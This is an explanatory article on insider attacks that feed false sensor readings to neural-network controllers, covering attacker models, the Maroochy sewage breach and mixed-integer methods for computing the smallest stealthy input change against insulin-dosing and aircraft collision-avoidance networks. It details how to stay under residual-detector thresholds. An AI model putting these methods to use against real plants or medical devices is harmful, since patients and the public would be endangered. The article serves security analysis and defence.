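# Insider attacks that feed false inputs to learned controllers

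## Learned controllers and how an insider differs from an outside attacker

A controller is the part of a machine or installation that reads measurements and decides what to do next. A thermostat is a simple controller that reads the room temperature and switches the boiler on or off. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers from equations that describe the physical process. A learned controller instead uses a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers that a computer has tuned on recorded data or by trial and error. Researchers have built learned controllers for traffic signals, insulin pumps and aircraft collision avoidance. The physical system being controlled, such as a road junction or a diabetic patient, is called the plant. The rule the controller uses to choose actions based on its observations is called its policy.

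The network's only contact with the plant is through a list of numbers. Someone who replaces those numbers can make it act on a wrong picture of the plant without changing its software. Security researchers call this false data injection, and it is older than learned controllers. In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) trace it to work on power grids, where an attacker could put errors into the operator's estimate of the grid's state without setting off an alarm. They apply the idea to neural networks that dose insulin and keep aircraft apart.

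An insider is an attacker who starts with trusted access to some part of the data pipeline, which is everything a measurement passes through between the sensor and the controller's input, including stored training data. A maintenance engineer could be an insider, and so could a thief with an operator's password. An outside attacker can act only through the physical scene and public interfaces. One view is that insiders are dangerous to a learned controller because they know the network. The other is that they are dangerous simply because they can write to the network's inputs, in which case keeping the network secret gives little protection.

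### Once round the control loop

In an invented example, a water tank supplies a small town. The tank, its pipes and the water in them are the plant. One sensor measures the level every minute and another measures the outflow. Both send their readings to a small industrial computer on the site, which sends them by cable or radio to a central computer. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, describe much the same layout in real industrial facilities. They also list two machines that matter a good deal for insiders: the historian, a server that collects and stores the readings, and the engineering workstation, from which staff can monitor the site computers and change their internal logic.

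The learned controller is at the far end of the link. Every minute it receives the level and the outflow and outputs a pump speed between 0 and 1. This command goes back over the network to the pump, which is the actuator (the component that acts on the plant). The pump changes the level and the sensor measures it again, which closes the loop.

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) gives a standard description of this loop under attack. It uses two symbols for every quantity that crosses the network. At time step $k$, the sensors measure $y_k$ and the controller receives $\tilde{y}_k$. The controller then sends the command $u_k$ and the actuators apply $\tilde{u}_k$. Normally, the two values in each pair are equal. False data injection on the measurements makes $\tilde{y}_k$ differ from $y_k$, and nothing in $\tilde{y}_k$ itself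 marks it as false.

Many plants therefore also have a residual detector, a program that predicts the next reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm when the actual reading is too far from the prediction. Suppose the toy pump at full speed raises the level by 0.10 metres a minute, while the town's use lowers it by 0.05. The level is 2.00 metres and the controller has set the pump to half speed, which replaces just what the town uses, so the model predicts 2.00 again. The sensor reports 2.01. The difference of 0.01 is the residual, and with a threshold of 0.03 no alarm sounds. If an attacker replaces the reading with 1.80, the residual becomes −0.20 and the alarm sounds. Without the detector, the controller would have sped up the pump as if the tank were running low, and an attacker who kept forging readings could have made the tank overflow.

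Where to put the threshold is a compromise. In the version of Teixeira and colleagues the alarm sounds when

$$\|r_k\| \ge \delta_r + \delta_\alpha ,$$

where $r_k$ is the residual, $\delta_r$ allows for ordinary noise and disturbance, and $\delta_\alpha$ is an extra margin that the engineer picks to keep false alarms below a tolerable rate. A tight margin wakes the night shift for nothing. A loose one leaves an attacker room underneath, and slow falsification can make use of that room. The detector also depends on the same link as the controller. It sits beside the controller and works from the received readings and the issued commands, so a falsehood that enters upstream reaches both.

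Attackers can enter this circuit at almost any point. Kravchik and Shabtai list six: the operator's display, the engineering workstation, the communication network, the site computer, the sensors and the actuators. A learned controller adds a seventh, the stored data that engineers use to train or retrain it. Tampering with that data is a poisoning attack, which changes what the controller learns. Feeding false readings to a trained controller is an evasion attack, which changes its inputs but not the controller itself. An insider with write access to the historian may be able to try either.

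### What there is to know about a network

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The commonest activation function in this literature is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer with input $x$, weight matrix $W$ and biases $b$, the output is

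$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) = \max(0,\; Wx + b),$$

and the output of one layer is the input of the next.

One neuron from the tank controller might have a weight of −0.5 on the level, a weight of 4 on the outflow, and a bias of 1. With a level of 2.00 and an outflow of 0.05, the total is −1.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 0.2, which ReLU outputs unchanged. If the reported level is 1.80 and the outflow stays the same, the total is 0.3. If the reported level is 2.60, the total is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero, as it would for any higher level. Anyone who knows the weights and bias can work this out in advance without going near the tank.

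A network's architecture is its layout: the number of inputs, the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the activation function. The weights, usually taken to include the biases, are the numbers set by training. For example, the insulin controller that Kashyap and colleagues study has 74 inputs, which are the latest 37 pairs of glucose and insulin values at five-minute intervals, or about three hours of history. It has two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and a single output, the next dose. That is nearly the whole architecture. A fully connected network of this shape has 74 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 = 6,250 weights, plus 101 biases. (Kashyap and colleagues print a total of 2,800 connections, but their sum uses five inputs where the description has 74.) Two networks with this same architecture can prescribe quite different doses for the same patient if their weights differ.

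In a white-box attack, the attacker has both the architecture and the weights, and can run a private copy of the controller to try out false readings until one produces the desired action. A black-box attacker has neither and can only observe some of the inputs and outputs. Kashyap and colleagues assume the white-box case. Their attacker finds the architecture in the documentation, gets the weights through read-only access to the system, and can change only the inputs. This description fits a technician who has permission to look at everything and a way to tamper with the sensors, but it would not fit most people who work at a plant.

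The definitions of white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks are not fully settled. Kravchik and Shabtai, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, split the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of measurements the network uses, the type of network with its training objective, and the learned weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows all four, gray-box if at least one is missing and the attacker cannot reconstruct it, and black-box if the attacker knows none. An insider who copies the weights file but never sees the training data therefore has only gray-box knowledge. Requiring the training data seems unnecessary for attacks that feed false inputs to a finished network, since the architecture and weights already determine every output. A gray-box attacker who lacks the weights can train a copy of the network, called a surrogate, on suitable data,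 design the false input on the copy, and hope that it works on the original.

### Three axes for placing an attacker

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe what an attacker knows about the neural network, but not what they know about the plant and its alarms or what they can access. Someone could have every weight and still be unable to change a single reading. Teixeira and colleagues addressed this by describing an attacker along three axes.

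Model knowledge comes first. It is the set $\mathcal{K} = \{\hat{\mathcal{P}}, \hat{\mathcal{F}}, \hat{\mathcal{D}}\}$, which contains the attacker's prior and possibly approximate models of the plant, the controller and the detector. A learned controller's weights belong only under $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$. The data scientist who trained the network may know $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ perfectly but not know what triggers the alarm, while a shift operator may know the alarm limits exactly and be only vaguely aware that the plant uses a neural network.

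Disclosure resources are the channels that the attacker can read. The record $\mathcal{I}_k$ contains all the measurements and commands that the attacker has collected from these channels up to step $k$. Reading alone does not affect the plant, but it can help the attacker prepare an attack that does.

Disruption resources are the channels that the attacker can change. For measurements,

$$\tilde{y}_k = y_k + \Gamma^y b_k ,$$

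where $b_k$ holds the false amounts and $\Gamma^y$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that says which channels they can enter. In the toy tank the true readings are a level of 2.01 and an outflow of 0.05. An attacker who can reach only the level sensor has a $\Gamma^y$ with a one in the first place and a zero in the second. Setting $b_k = -0.21$ gives the controller a level of 1.80, and the outflow reading still arrives as 0.05 whatever the attacker might prefer. A matching equation covers false commands to the actuators, and a separate term covers physical interference such as opening a valve by hand.

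The attack policy then ties these together:

$$a_k = g(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{I}_k).$$

At each step the attacker's move $a_k$ is a function $g$ of what the attacker knew at the start and has read since. Disruption resources limit which signals the attacker can change, and are not an input to $g$. Teixeira and colleagues assumed a linear controller, so their theorems about stealth and damage do not automatically apply to a neural network, but the axes do not depend on that assumption.

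Some attacks need very little knowledge. In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and later substitutes them for the live ones. Teixeira and colleagues assume that this attacker has no model knowledge ($\mathcal{K} = \emptyset$) but can read and write on the affected channels. They staged a replay attack on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks under wireless control. About 90 seconds into the run, the attacker began replaying old data from one sensor, and ten seconds later opened a tap on one of the upper tanks. The tank was empty by about 180 seconds. The replay continued until about 280 seconds, by which time the rig had returned to its normal state, and the residual never reached the alarm threshold.

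Playing back old readings required no model of the plant, but the attacker had replaced only one sensor and so had to know how the tanks connected in order to steal water where no other sensor would register the loss. Teixeira and colleagues place the covert attack at the opposite end of the range of required knowledge, because it takes full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector. They also describe an attack that requires a perfect model of the plant but no live readings, so knowledge of a plant and access to its readings are separate requirements.

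The table places five attackers on the axes. Only the replay attack's position comes from Teixeira and colleagues. The other four rows extend their scheme to attackers they did not discuss, and the entries describe a typical case.

| Attacker | Model knowledge | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who alters a road sign | Public facts, perhaps a similar vehicle to practise on | Nothing inside the pipeline | The scene in front of the camera |
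| Replay attacker | None for the playback itself | The channels to be replayed | The same channels, often with physical tampering alongside |
| Vehicle with valid credentials | Usually neither weights nor alarm settings | Its own surroundings and public signals | Its own reports |
| Plant engineer | Plant and alarms in detail, the network perhaps not | Most live and stored readings | Calibration, site computers, sometimes the thresholds |
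| Stolen account | Little at first | Whatever the account can open | Whatever the account can write to |

The road sign attack fits this scheme awkwardly. Stickers on a sign change the scene before the camera measures it. The camera records the altered scene correctly and the image arrives intact, so $\tilde{y}_k = y_k$ and this outsider's $\Gamma^y$ is all zeros.

The classification of a stolen account tends to change as the thief learns about the plant. A thief who starts with a password and no understanding of the plant can read the historian for a month and gradually turn the record $\mathcal{I}_k$ into something like $\mathcal{K}$, a rough model of how the plant behaves and maybe a surrogate of the network. Most of the other rows also have unclear boundaries. For example, an engineer at a plant whose learned controller was supplied by a vendor as a sealed unit may know less about the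 network than a graduate student who has read the vendor's papers.

### What the insider can do that the outsider cannot

The outsider at the road sign has to alter it with paint and stickers. The alteration has to survive rain, glare and the changing angle of an approaching car without looking odd enough for a passer-by to report it, so the outsider usually wants a small or at least inconspicuous change. Research on fooling neural networks began with the same constraint. Kravchik and Shabtai trace interest in the subject to the discovery that altering a few pixels, too slightly for the human eye to notice, could make a network mislabel an image. The perturbation budget, an assumed cap on how much the attacker may change the inputs, comes from this line of research.

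For an insider who writes numbers directly, the cap on the size of the change needs another justification. A large change takes no more effort to type than a small one. The false value reaches the network without being distorted by a lens or the weather, and in many plants no person looks at the individual reading. An insider may still prefer small changes to avoid setting off alarms. Limiting the attacker to, say, five per cent of each reading therefore means guessing how those alarms behave, even if the study doesn't mention them.

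The insider also has more time. The sticker affects a car only for the seconds it takes to pass, and then the outsider has to wait for the next one. A person with lasting access to a level sensor's calibration can alter the readings slightly every minute for weeks, and can stop when a colleague gets curious. The insider may also know the thresholds. An engineer who set the tank's alarm at 0.03 metres doesn't need trial and error to learn what will trigger it.

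Authentication establishes who sent a message. A digital signature can prove that a report came from a certain device and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true, for example that the water stood at 1.80 metres. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) makes this point about connected vehicles, where an attacker with compromised credentials can send false reports through a cryptographically protected channel. In the paper's simulation, the attacker can send false reports only about its own arm of the junction. Encryption and signatures keep out outsiders who lack valid credentials, but they don't stop an insider who has them from sending false data.

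The main constraint on the insider is that the readings must be consistent with each other and with what the plant can physically do. Kravchik and Shabtai give the example of a valve. When it opens, the water level should rise, and if the level stays the same or rises faster than usual, either the sensor is faulty or somebody has falsified its reading. In the toy tank, a drop from 2.01 to 1.80 in one minute would require the town to use about five times its normal draw, but the outflow meter would show no such increase. A tired operator might still miss the discrepancy, but a residual detector with a sensible threshold should catch it.

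False inputs are hardest to keep plausible when the insider can alter only some of the channels, because the others still deliver true values that the false ones can be checked against. Teixeira and colleagues report that earlier work established conditions under which a replay attack on every measurement channel stays hidden. Those conditions don't guarantee this when the attack covers only some channels, and the attacker may need to know the plant's structure to avoid contradictions. Altering every channel can also be impractical. Rewriting all 74 inputs of the insulin controller would take 74 false injections every five minutes, which Kashyap and colleagues dismiss as impractical before turning to attacks on a few chosen inputs.

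This bears on the disagreement over whether knowledge or access matters more. An attacker who controls every channel can succeed while knowing almost nothing, but knowledge becomes useful when the attacker controls only one or two. The water-tank thief needed to know about the pipes, and an insider with twenty years at the plant would know about them without ever having opened a file of network weights.

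### Employees, stolen accounts and credentialed participants

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". This covers former staff, and CISA's examples also include contractors, vendors, repair workers and the people who develop an organisation's products. For a learned controller, insiders therefore include the people who installed the sensors, those who maintain the radio link and those who trained the network, and they may work for three different firms.

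An insider in this ordinary sense is an employee or contractor. Insiders usually have access and know the plant well, including which alarms the control room ignores. The employer has some control over them through vetting, supervision and the power to withdraw access when they leave. CISA also counts unintentional threats. A technician who carelessly enters the wrong scale factor for a level sensor sends the controller the same wrong numbers as a saboteur would, with the same effect on the pump.

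An attacker who takes over an account is an outsider, and CISA's definition has no separate category for them. In the data pipeline they look the same as an insider, because their commands arrive under a valid name with valid permissions. Background checks on staff do not prevent this. Such an attacker usually knows little about the plant, but will know more if a real employee is helping, an arrangement CISA lists as a collusive threat. Changes in working habits have also made it harder to tell insiders from outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide included new material on how remote and hybrid work alter an organisation's control over physical and digital access, and on the use of AI to deceive.

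Credentialed participants are a separate case. Some systems are designed to take measurements from large numbers of outsiders. For example, a junction may count cars from the messages that cars send, and a grid operator may take readings from equipment in private homes. Each participant has legitimate credentials but no other tie to the operator, which cannot practically vet them all. One participant usually controls only a small part of the input. Whether that is enough to change the controller's actions depends on how the system combines the reports and how strongly the policy responds to any one of them. Both factors have little to do with how much the operator trusts its own staff.

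### The Maroochy sewage attack of 2000

In early 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact. The system had 142 of these stations, each with a small computer that exchanged radio messages with the control room. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, call the case the first widely known example of someone maliciously breaking into a control system.

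Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the events in detail. The attacker had been site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the control system for the local council. He resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement with the firm, applied for a job with the council, and heard in January that it would not hire him. He had one of the contractor's station computers, a laptop with the contractor's configuration software, and a suitable radio. He drove around the district with this equipment in his car and sent the system false data and instructions.

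The system accepted the messages as genuine because it recognised a station by its number, and he had given his machine the number of a real one. The council at first suspected a bad installation. Hunter Watertech came back, reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. The system kept no log of its traffic, so the engineers could see little beyond status messages such as "pump running".

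In early February the contractor installed a logging program and traced the problem to pumping station 14. An engineer went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then renumbered it as station 3, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. Such messages arrived on 16 March. He blocked them for a while, until the intruder switched to number 1 and briefly shut the engineer's computer out of the network.

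According to the laboratory, the engineers took nearly two months to confirm that a person was causing the faults. The trial evidence summarised by Abrams and Weiss dates the offences from 9 February, not late January, which would shorten that to about five weeks. Either way, the operators spent weeks treating an attack as a malfunction, with the system's installers on hand to help.

The attack continued after the engineers recognised it. The faults grew worse, the central computer could no longer control the system properly, and the council sent workers out to run pumps by hand. On 26 March, ten days after the engineers confirmed the attack, a station overflowed. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, puts the spill at 800,000 litres of raw sewage. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the sewage fouled more than 500 metres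 of open drain in a residential area and flowed into a tidal canal. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and the contractor reportedly spent over 500,000. On the night of 23 April, after someone had disabled the alarms at four stations, police stopped the former supervisor's car and found the equipment inside. The number of faults did not return to normal until October.

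A jury convicted him of 26 counts of unauthorised computer use and several other charges, including causing serious environmental harm, and he received two years in prison. In 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside the convictions on counts 21 to 26 but left the sentence unchanged, according to Queensland Judgments, a database of the state's court decisions.

This attacker scores high on all three axes. Witnesses at the trial said that whoever was responsible knew the system better than even the council's technical staff were likely to. He could communicate with the stations by radio and send them both data and instructions. Abrams and Weiss call him the "ultimate insider", although he never worked for the organisation he attacked and had no current authorisation. He used a station number in place of credentials, and he could choose the number.

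The Maroochy case is limited as evidence about false inputs to controllers. Much of the damage came from altered settings and direct commands to the pumps, and the accounts do not separate their effects from those of the false reports. No learned controller was involved. The misdiagnosis carries over best, and a learned controller could make it worse. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance issued in December 2025 by security agencies from seven countries, covers AI in the computer systems that run physical processes. It warns that models can drift over time and gradually stop matching the process they run. The warning is sound, but drift also gives operators another innocent explanation when a controller begins to behave oddly. They might blame the model, as people at Maroochy blamed the installation, and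 retrain it on false readings if those had been going into the historian all along.

A news search in late 2026 found no public case of an insider attacking a learned controller. Recent prosecutions involve more familiar kinds of sabotage. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a former infrastructure engineer in New Jersey who deleted administrator accounts at an industrial firm, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare its servers. He was sentenced to 32 months in prison. An extortionist has to reveal the attack to get paid, but an insider who slightly alters a sensor reading has good reason to let the plant's owners keep looking for a fault. One empty search is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, but it does mean that what researchers know about insider attacks on learned controllers comes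 from simulations and the laboratory.

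## The view that knowledge of the network is the danger: computing the smallest false input

The case for treating knowledge of the network as the danger is that an attacker who has the weights can calculate the smallest change to the readings that produces a chosen action, or prove that no such change exists. This is a stronger method than trying out false readings on a private copy of the learned controller, which is slow and, if it fails, doesn't prove that nothing would have worked.

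Kashyap and colleagues wrote ReLUSyn to do this calculation for one medical controller and two aviation controllers. Their white-box attacker can change only the inputs, and the network must use ReLU neurons. The calculation starts from the true readings, so the attacker must be able to see the live data as well as the weights file, but their list of assumptions omits access to the live data.

People who hold this view have in mind an attacker who can reach only a few inputs. If the attacker picked two readings at random, large changes would probably set off the error detection, and small ones would probably leave the output unchanged. To change the output undetected, the attacker has to know which inputs affect it most at that moment and how far to move them. For a network with dozens of inputs, the attacker can calculate this from the weights but can't learn it from years of experience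 at the plant.

### Turning a network into linear constraints

A linear program is a problem of choosing numbers to make some total as small or as large as possible, under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples of those numbers. Software can solve very large linear programs and guarantee that no better answer exists. A neural network almost fits this form, since each neuron's weighted total, $z$, is such a sum. The only exception is the ReLU function, because its graph bends at zero.

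The usual remedy gives each neuron an extra variable $b$, a switch that can only be 0 or 1. With whole-number variables among the others, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. For a neuron with output $h = \max(0, z)$, four constraints are enough:

$$h \ge z, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le z + M(1-b), \qquad h \le Mb .$$

Here $M$ is a constant at least as large as the largest possible value of $|z|$. When $b = 1$, the constraint $h \le z + M(1-b)$ becomes $h \le z$. Together with $h \ge z$, this forces $h = z$, so the neuron is on. When $b = 0$, the constraint $h \le Mb$ becomes $h \le 0$, which forces $h = 0$, so the neuron is off. The solver cannot pick the wrong setting. If $z = 1$, for example, $b = 0$ would require $h$ to be both zero and at least 1.

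The encoding is exact. When these constraints are written for every neuron and each layer's outputs feed into the next layer's totals, every solution consists of an input and the values the network computes from it. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), this "big-M" version is the most widely used in the literature. Kashyap and colleagues describe an equivalent version, which writes $z$ as the difference of two non-negative numbers and uses the switch to hold one of them at zero. In practice, they pass the max function to Gurobi, a commercial solver, which converts it internally.

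The attacker's wishes go in as further constraints. One sets the wanted output, and others cap how far each reading may move. If $\Delta_i$ is the change to reading $i$, the solver minimizes

$$\sum_i c_i\,|\Delta_i| ,$$

where the coefficient $c_i$ expresses how hard that reading is to falsify. An absolute value also bends at zero, but it needs no switch here. A helper variable that must be at least $\Delta_i$ and at least $-\Delta_i$ will settle at $|\Delta_i|$ once the solver makes it as small as possible.

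### A heater with two readings

Take an invented heater controller with two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is how far the room is below its target temperature, and $x_2$ is the temperature of the water already in the radiators. Both use a scale on which 1 is an ordinary value. The network has two hidden neurons, and its output $y$ is the heater's power in kilowatts:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

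At $x = (1, 1)$ the total for $h_1$ is 1, so that neuron is on. The total for $h_2$ is −0.5, so that neuron is off, and the heater runs at $y = 1$.

Suppose an attacker wants an output of 1.5. With $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off, the output is $2x_1 - x_2$. The attacker can reach 1.5 by raising $x_1$ by 0.25 or by lowering $x_2$ by 0.5. No combination of the two gives a smaller total change than 0.25, because changing $x_1$ moves the output twice as far as changing $x_2$ by the same amount. If the sensor behind $x_1$ is in a locked cabinet, the attacker can give changes to $x_1$ a coefficient of 3 in the solver's objective. The weighted change is then 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so the solver changes $x_2$ instead.

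Now suppose an alarm sounds when $x_1$ moves by more than 0.1. The solver changes $x_1$ by the full 0.1, which raises the output to 1.2, and lowers $x_2$ by 0.3 to get the rest. The total change rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so the alarm makes the attack require a larger change but doesn't prevent it. With a heater, an attacker could guess even without the weights that colder radiators call for more heat, but would need the weights to calculate the exact change. In a larger network, the weights may also be the only way to find which direction to change the inputs.

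The switches matter when a change is large enough to turn a neuron on or off. Suppose the attacker wants to shut the heater down through $x_2$ alone. At first $y$ falls by 1 for every unit that $x_2$ rises, which suggests $x_2$ must reach 2. But at 1.5 the neuron $h_2$ turns on and the output starts falling three times as fast, so the heater shuts off when $x_2$ reaches about 1.67. Extrapolating from the initial slope would make the change 50% larger than necessary.

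If $M$ is too small, the calculation can miss real attacks. With $M = 1$, for example, the constraint $h_1 \le Mb$ would cap $h_1$ at 1. The solver would then find no attack that reaches 1.5, although one of size 0.25 exists. An attacker who made this mistake would miss a working attack, and a defender would wrongly believe the controller was safe from it.

### Searching through the switches

The heater's two neurons have four on/off patterns, and each pattern gives an ordinary linear program. A network with 100 hidden neurons has $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to check one by one. Solvers use branch and bound instead. The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a limit that no real attack can beat. It then fixes one switch at 0 and at 1, solves both versions, and repeats this with the remaining switches.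 It drops any branch whose limit is worse than an attack it has already found.

The speed of this method depends on how closely the relaxed problem matches the real network. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of a neuron with the total $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ and inputs between 0 and 1. At $(1, 0)$ the total is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but with the switch at one half the relaxed constraints allow an output of 0.25. Such errors build up over the layers, and the solver has to branch to remove them.

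Tighter bounds make the problem smaller. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) replaces the single constant $M$ with separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron, calculated over the inputs the attacker is allowed to reach. A neuron needs no switch if its bounds show that it stays on, or stays off, throughout that range. On one network that recognizes handwritten digits, the program took 3.5 seconds per image on average, compared with 58 seconds when the bounds were calculated over all possible images. Limiting the attacker to a smaller range of inputs therefore also makes the best remaining attack easier to compute.

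No known method is fast on every network, since the problem is NP-complete. Running time can also differ by orders of magnitude between equivalent formulations of the same problem, as Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *FormuEvo*. They used language models to search for faster formulations and sped up solvers by up to 5.5 times on a set of problems that included neural network verification. Slow running times in an older paper are therefore poor evidence that an attack is impractical.

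### What the search found in three controllers

The artificial pancreas in ReLUSyn's tests has two networks besides the main one. They learn a lower and an upper limit for its output and serve as the alarm. An attack that keeps the output just under the upper limit goes unnoticed, so Kashyap and colleagues looked for input changes that raise the output as far as the limit allows. Their solver first made the output as large as possible, then chose the smallest change among equally effective attacks. The experiments therefore measure how much damage an attack can do while staying under the upper limit, which is slightly different from finding the smallest change that does a given amount of damage.

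The other two systems help aircraft avoid each other. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 networks in place of a large lookup table. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five actions: carry on, turn weakly left, turn strongly left, turn weakly right and turn strongly right. The aircraft takes the action with the lowest score. HCAS, the Horizontal Collision Avoidance System, works in a similar way with a smaller network. To make either system choose a particular wrong action, the attacker needs four constraints on the output, each putting that action's score below one of the other four.

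Each attempt in the table uses one set of readings, one choice of which inputs to change and, for the aircraft, one wrong action to aim for.

| System | Inputs changed | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Average solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pancreas | 1 | 15,170 | 342 | 2.3% | under 1 s |
| Artificial pancreas | 2 | 553,705 | 4,944 | 0.9% | under 1 s |
| Artificial pancreas | 74 (all) | 205 | 205 | 100% | under 1 s |
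| HCAS | 1 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 4 s |
| HCAS | 2 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 33 s |
| HCAS | 3 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 41 s |
| ACAS Xu | 1 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 100 s |
| ACAS Xu | 2 | 40 | 9 | 23% | 9 min |
| ACAS Xu | 3 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 24 min |
| ACAS Xu | 4 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 84 min |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2 h |

The low success rates for the pancreas are the paper's best evidence that knowledge of the network matters. A pair of inputs picked blindly fails more than 99 times in 100, even when the solver works out the best change to make to that pair. An attacker with the weights can test all 2,701 pairs on a private copy, which Kashyap and colleagues say takes under 17 seconds, and new readings arrive only every five minutes. In their largest group of tests, which used 201 sets of readings, about 12 pairs per set worked on average, so an attacker who tests every pair will often find one that works.

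Kashyap and colleagues did not, however, test an attacker who guesses without knowing the network. Every attempt in the table uses the network's weights. Even in the attempts they call "random", the solver still calculates the best change, but for a looser goal. They assume that an attacker who changes all 74 inputs would corrupt the output without any calculation. That seems likely for large changes, but nobody measured it for changes within the alarm limits. The comparison between knowing and not knowing the network is inferred from how rare the successful pairs are.

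### Checking the claims against the tables

Changing two of the pancreas's inputs succeeds less often than changing one, partly because the limits differed. In the largest group of tests, a single input could change by up to 20, but each input in a pair could change by only 5. Kashyap and colleagues write that a small change to one input, such as 5 either way, is in many cases enough to cause harm, but their detailed results for a single input with that limit list no successes in 222 attempts.

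The summary totals include some successes of that kind, but they seem to come from a series of tests missing from the detailed tables. The totals fit the tables only if they include this series, which aimed for an output between 204 and 210 when the correct output was 204. Subtracting all the other results leaves the series with 49 successes out of 74 for single inputs and 2,562 out of 2,701 for pairs. It would then account for more than half of all the two-input successes, although it used only one set of readings and its target range began at the correct output, so even a tiny rise may have counted. Without that series, the success rate for pairs falls from 0.9 to 0.4 per cent.

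Other figures are inconsistent too. The introduction gives about 7,000 successful attacks on the pancreas, but the summary table adds up to 5,491. The text gives the pancreas network 50 neurons in each hidden layer, but the table of architectures gives it 8. With 8, it would have 664 weights instead of the 6,250 that follow from the text, and the millisecond solving times would be much less impressive. The paper gives ACAS Xu five hidden layers in one place and six in another. Six is right, according to the annual verification competition that uses these networks. The paper lists HCAS with five inputs and three outputs, but the number of attempts fits three inputs and five outputs. For attacks that dictate the two lowest scores in HCAS, the detailed table has 14 successes in 28 attempts, but the summary has one in seven.

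The last row of the ACAS Xu results is also unreliable. An attacker who can change all five inputs can leave one alone, so the success rate should be at least as high as with four inputs under the same conditions. Instead, it drops from 40 to 10 per cent. The solver most plausibly ran out of time on the larger problem, since Kashyap and colleagues report time-outs on this system. If so, some of the failures show only that the search didn't finish.

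All 7 attempts on HCAS and all 25 on ACAS Xu to dictate the order of all five scores failed. An attacker might want this control to avoid a suspicious ranking, such as a strong left turn followed by a weak right turn. The HCAS attempts had no cap on the size of the change. These runs ended within the seven-hour limit, so the failures appear to prove that no such attack existed for those readings. This offers little protection in flight, because the aircraft acts only on the lowest score. It would matter more if the system also monitored the rest of the ranking, which the networks already calculate.

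Kashyap and colleagues argue that an attacker could repeat these attacks while two aircraft are near each other. This is doubtful for ACAS Xu because, by their own figures, computing an attack took an average of 100 seconds for the easiest kind and 24 minutes for three inputs. The attacker would have to prepare for a predicted encounter or use a faster approximate method, such as following the network's gradients. Kashyap wrote in the 2020 thesis behind the project, *Security analysis of deep neural network-based cyber-physical systems*, that the method could handle ACAS Xu only with suitable intervals for the inputs and outputs and an objective tailored to the attack.

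### From a changed output to harm

Each experiment changes the inputs once and records the output, without simulating a patient or a flight. Kashyap and colleagues warn that many small overdoses could add up to a lethal one. This is possible, but extra insulin lowers blood sugar, and later readings would reflect that. The attacker would have to keep falsifying readings as the patient's blood sugar changed, and the paper doesn't test whether the attack would still work.

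The paper's units and values also make the medical meaning of the attack uncertain, though they don't affect its mathematics. The paper gives blood glucose readings of 0 to 0.3 milligrams per decilitre and insulin values of 100 to 300. A healthy person's blood glucose is around 100 milligrams per decilitre, so the two labels may have been swapped. Kashyap and colleagues also state the output in milligrams per decilitre, a unit of concentration, not dose. They say that the dose is zero most of the time, yet they describe typical outputs between 100 and 300. If the network predicts blood glucose, raising its output by 10 could still lead to too much insulin, but only through whatever calculation turns the prediction into a dose.

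The experiments also assume that the attacker can alter each value in the pancreas's three-hour history separately. A false sensor reading enters at the newest position and moves back one place every five minutes. To alter only the value from an hour ago, an attacker would have to rewrite the controller's stored history, because a false reading sent an hour ago would already have influenced a dozen decisions. An insider with write access to the memory can do this, but someone who has only tampered with the sensor can't.

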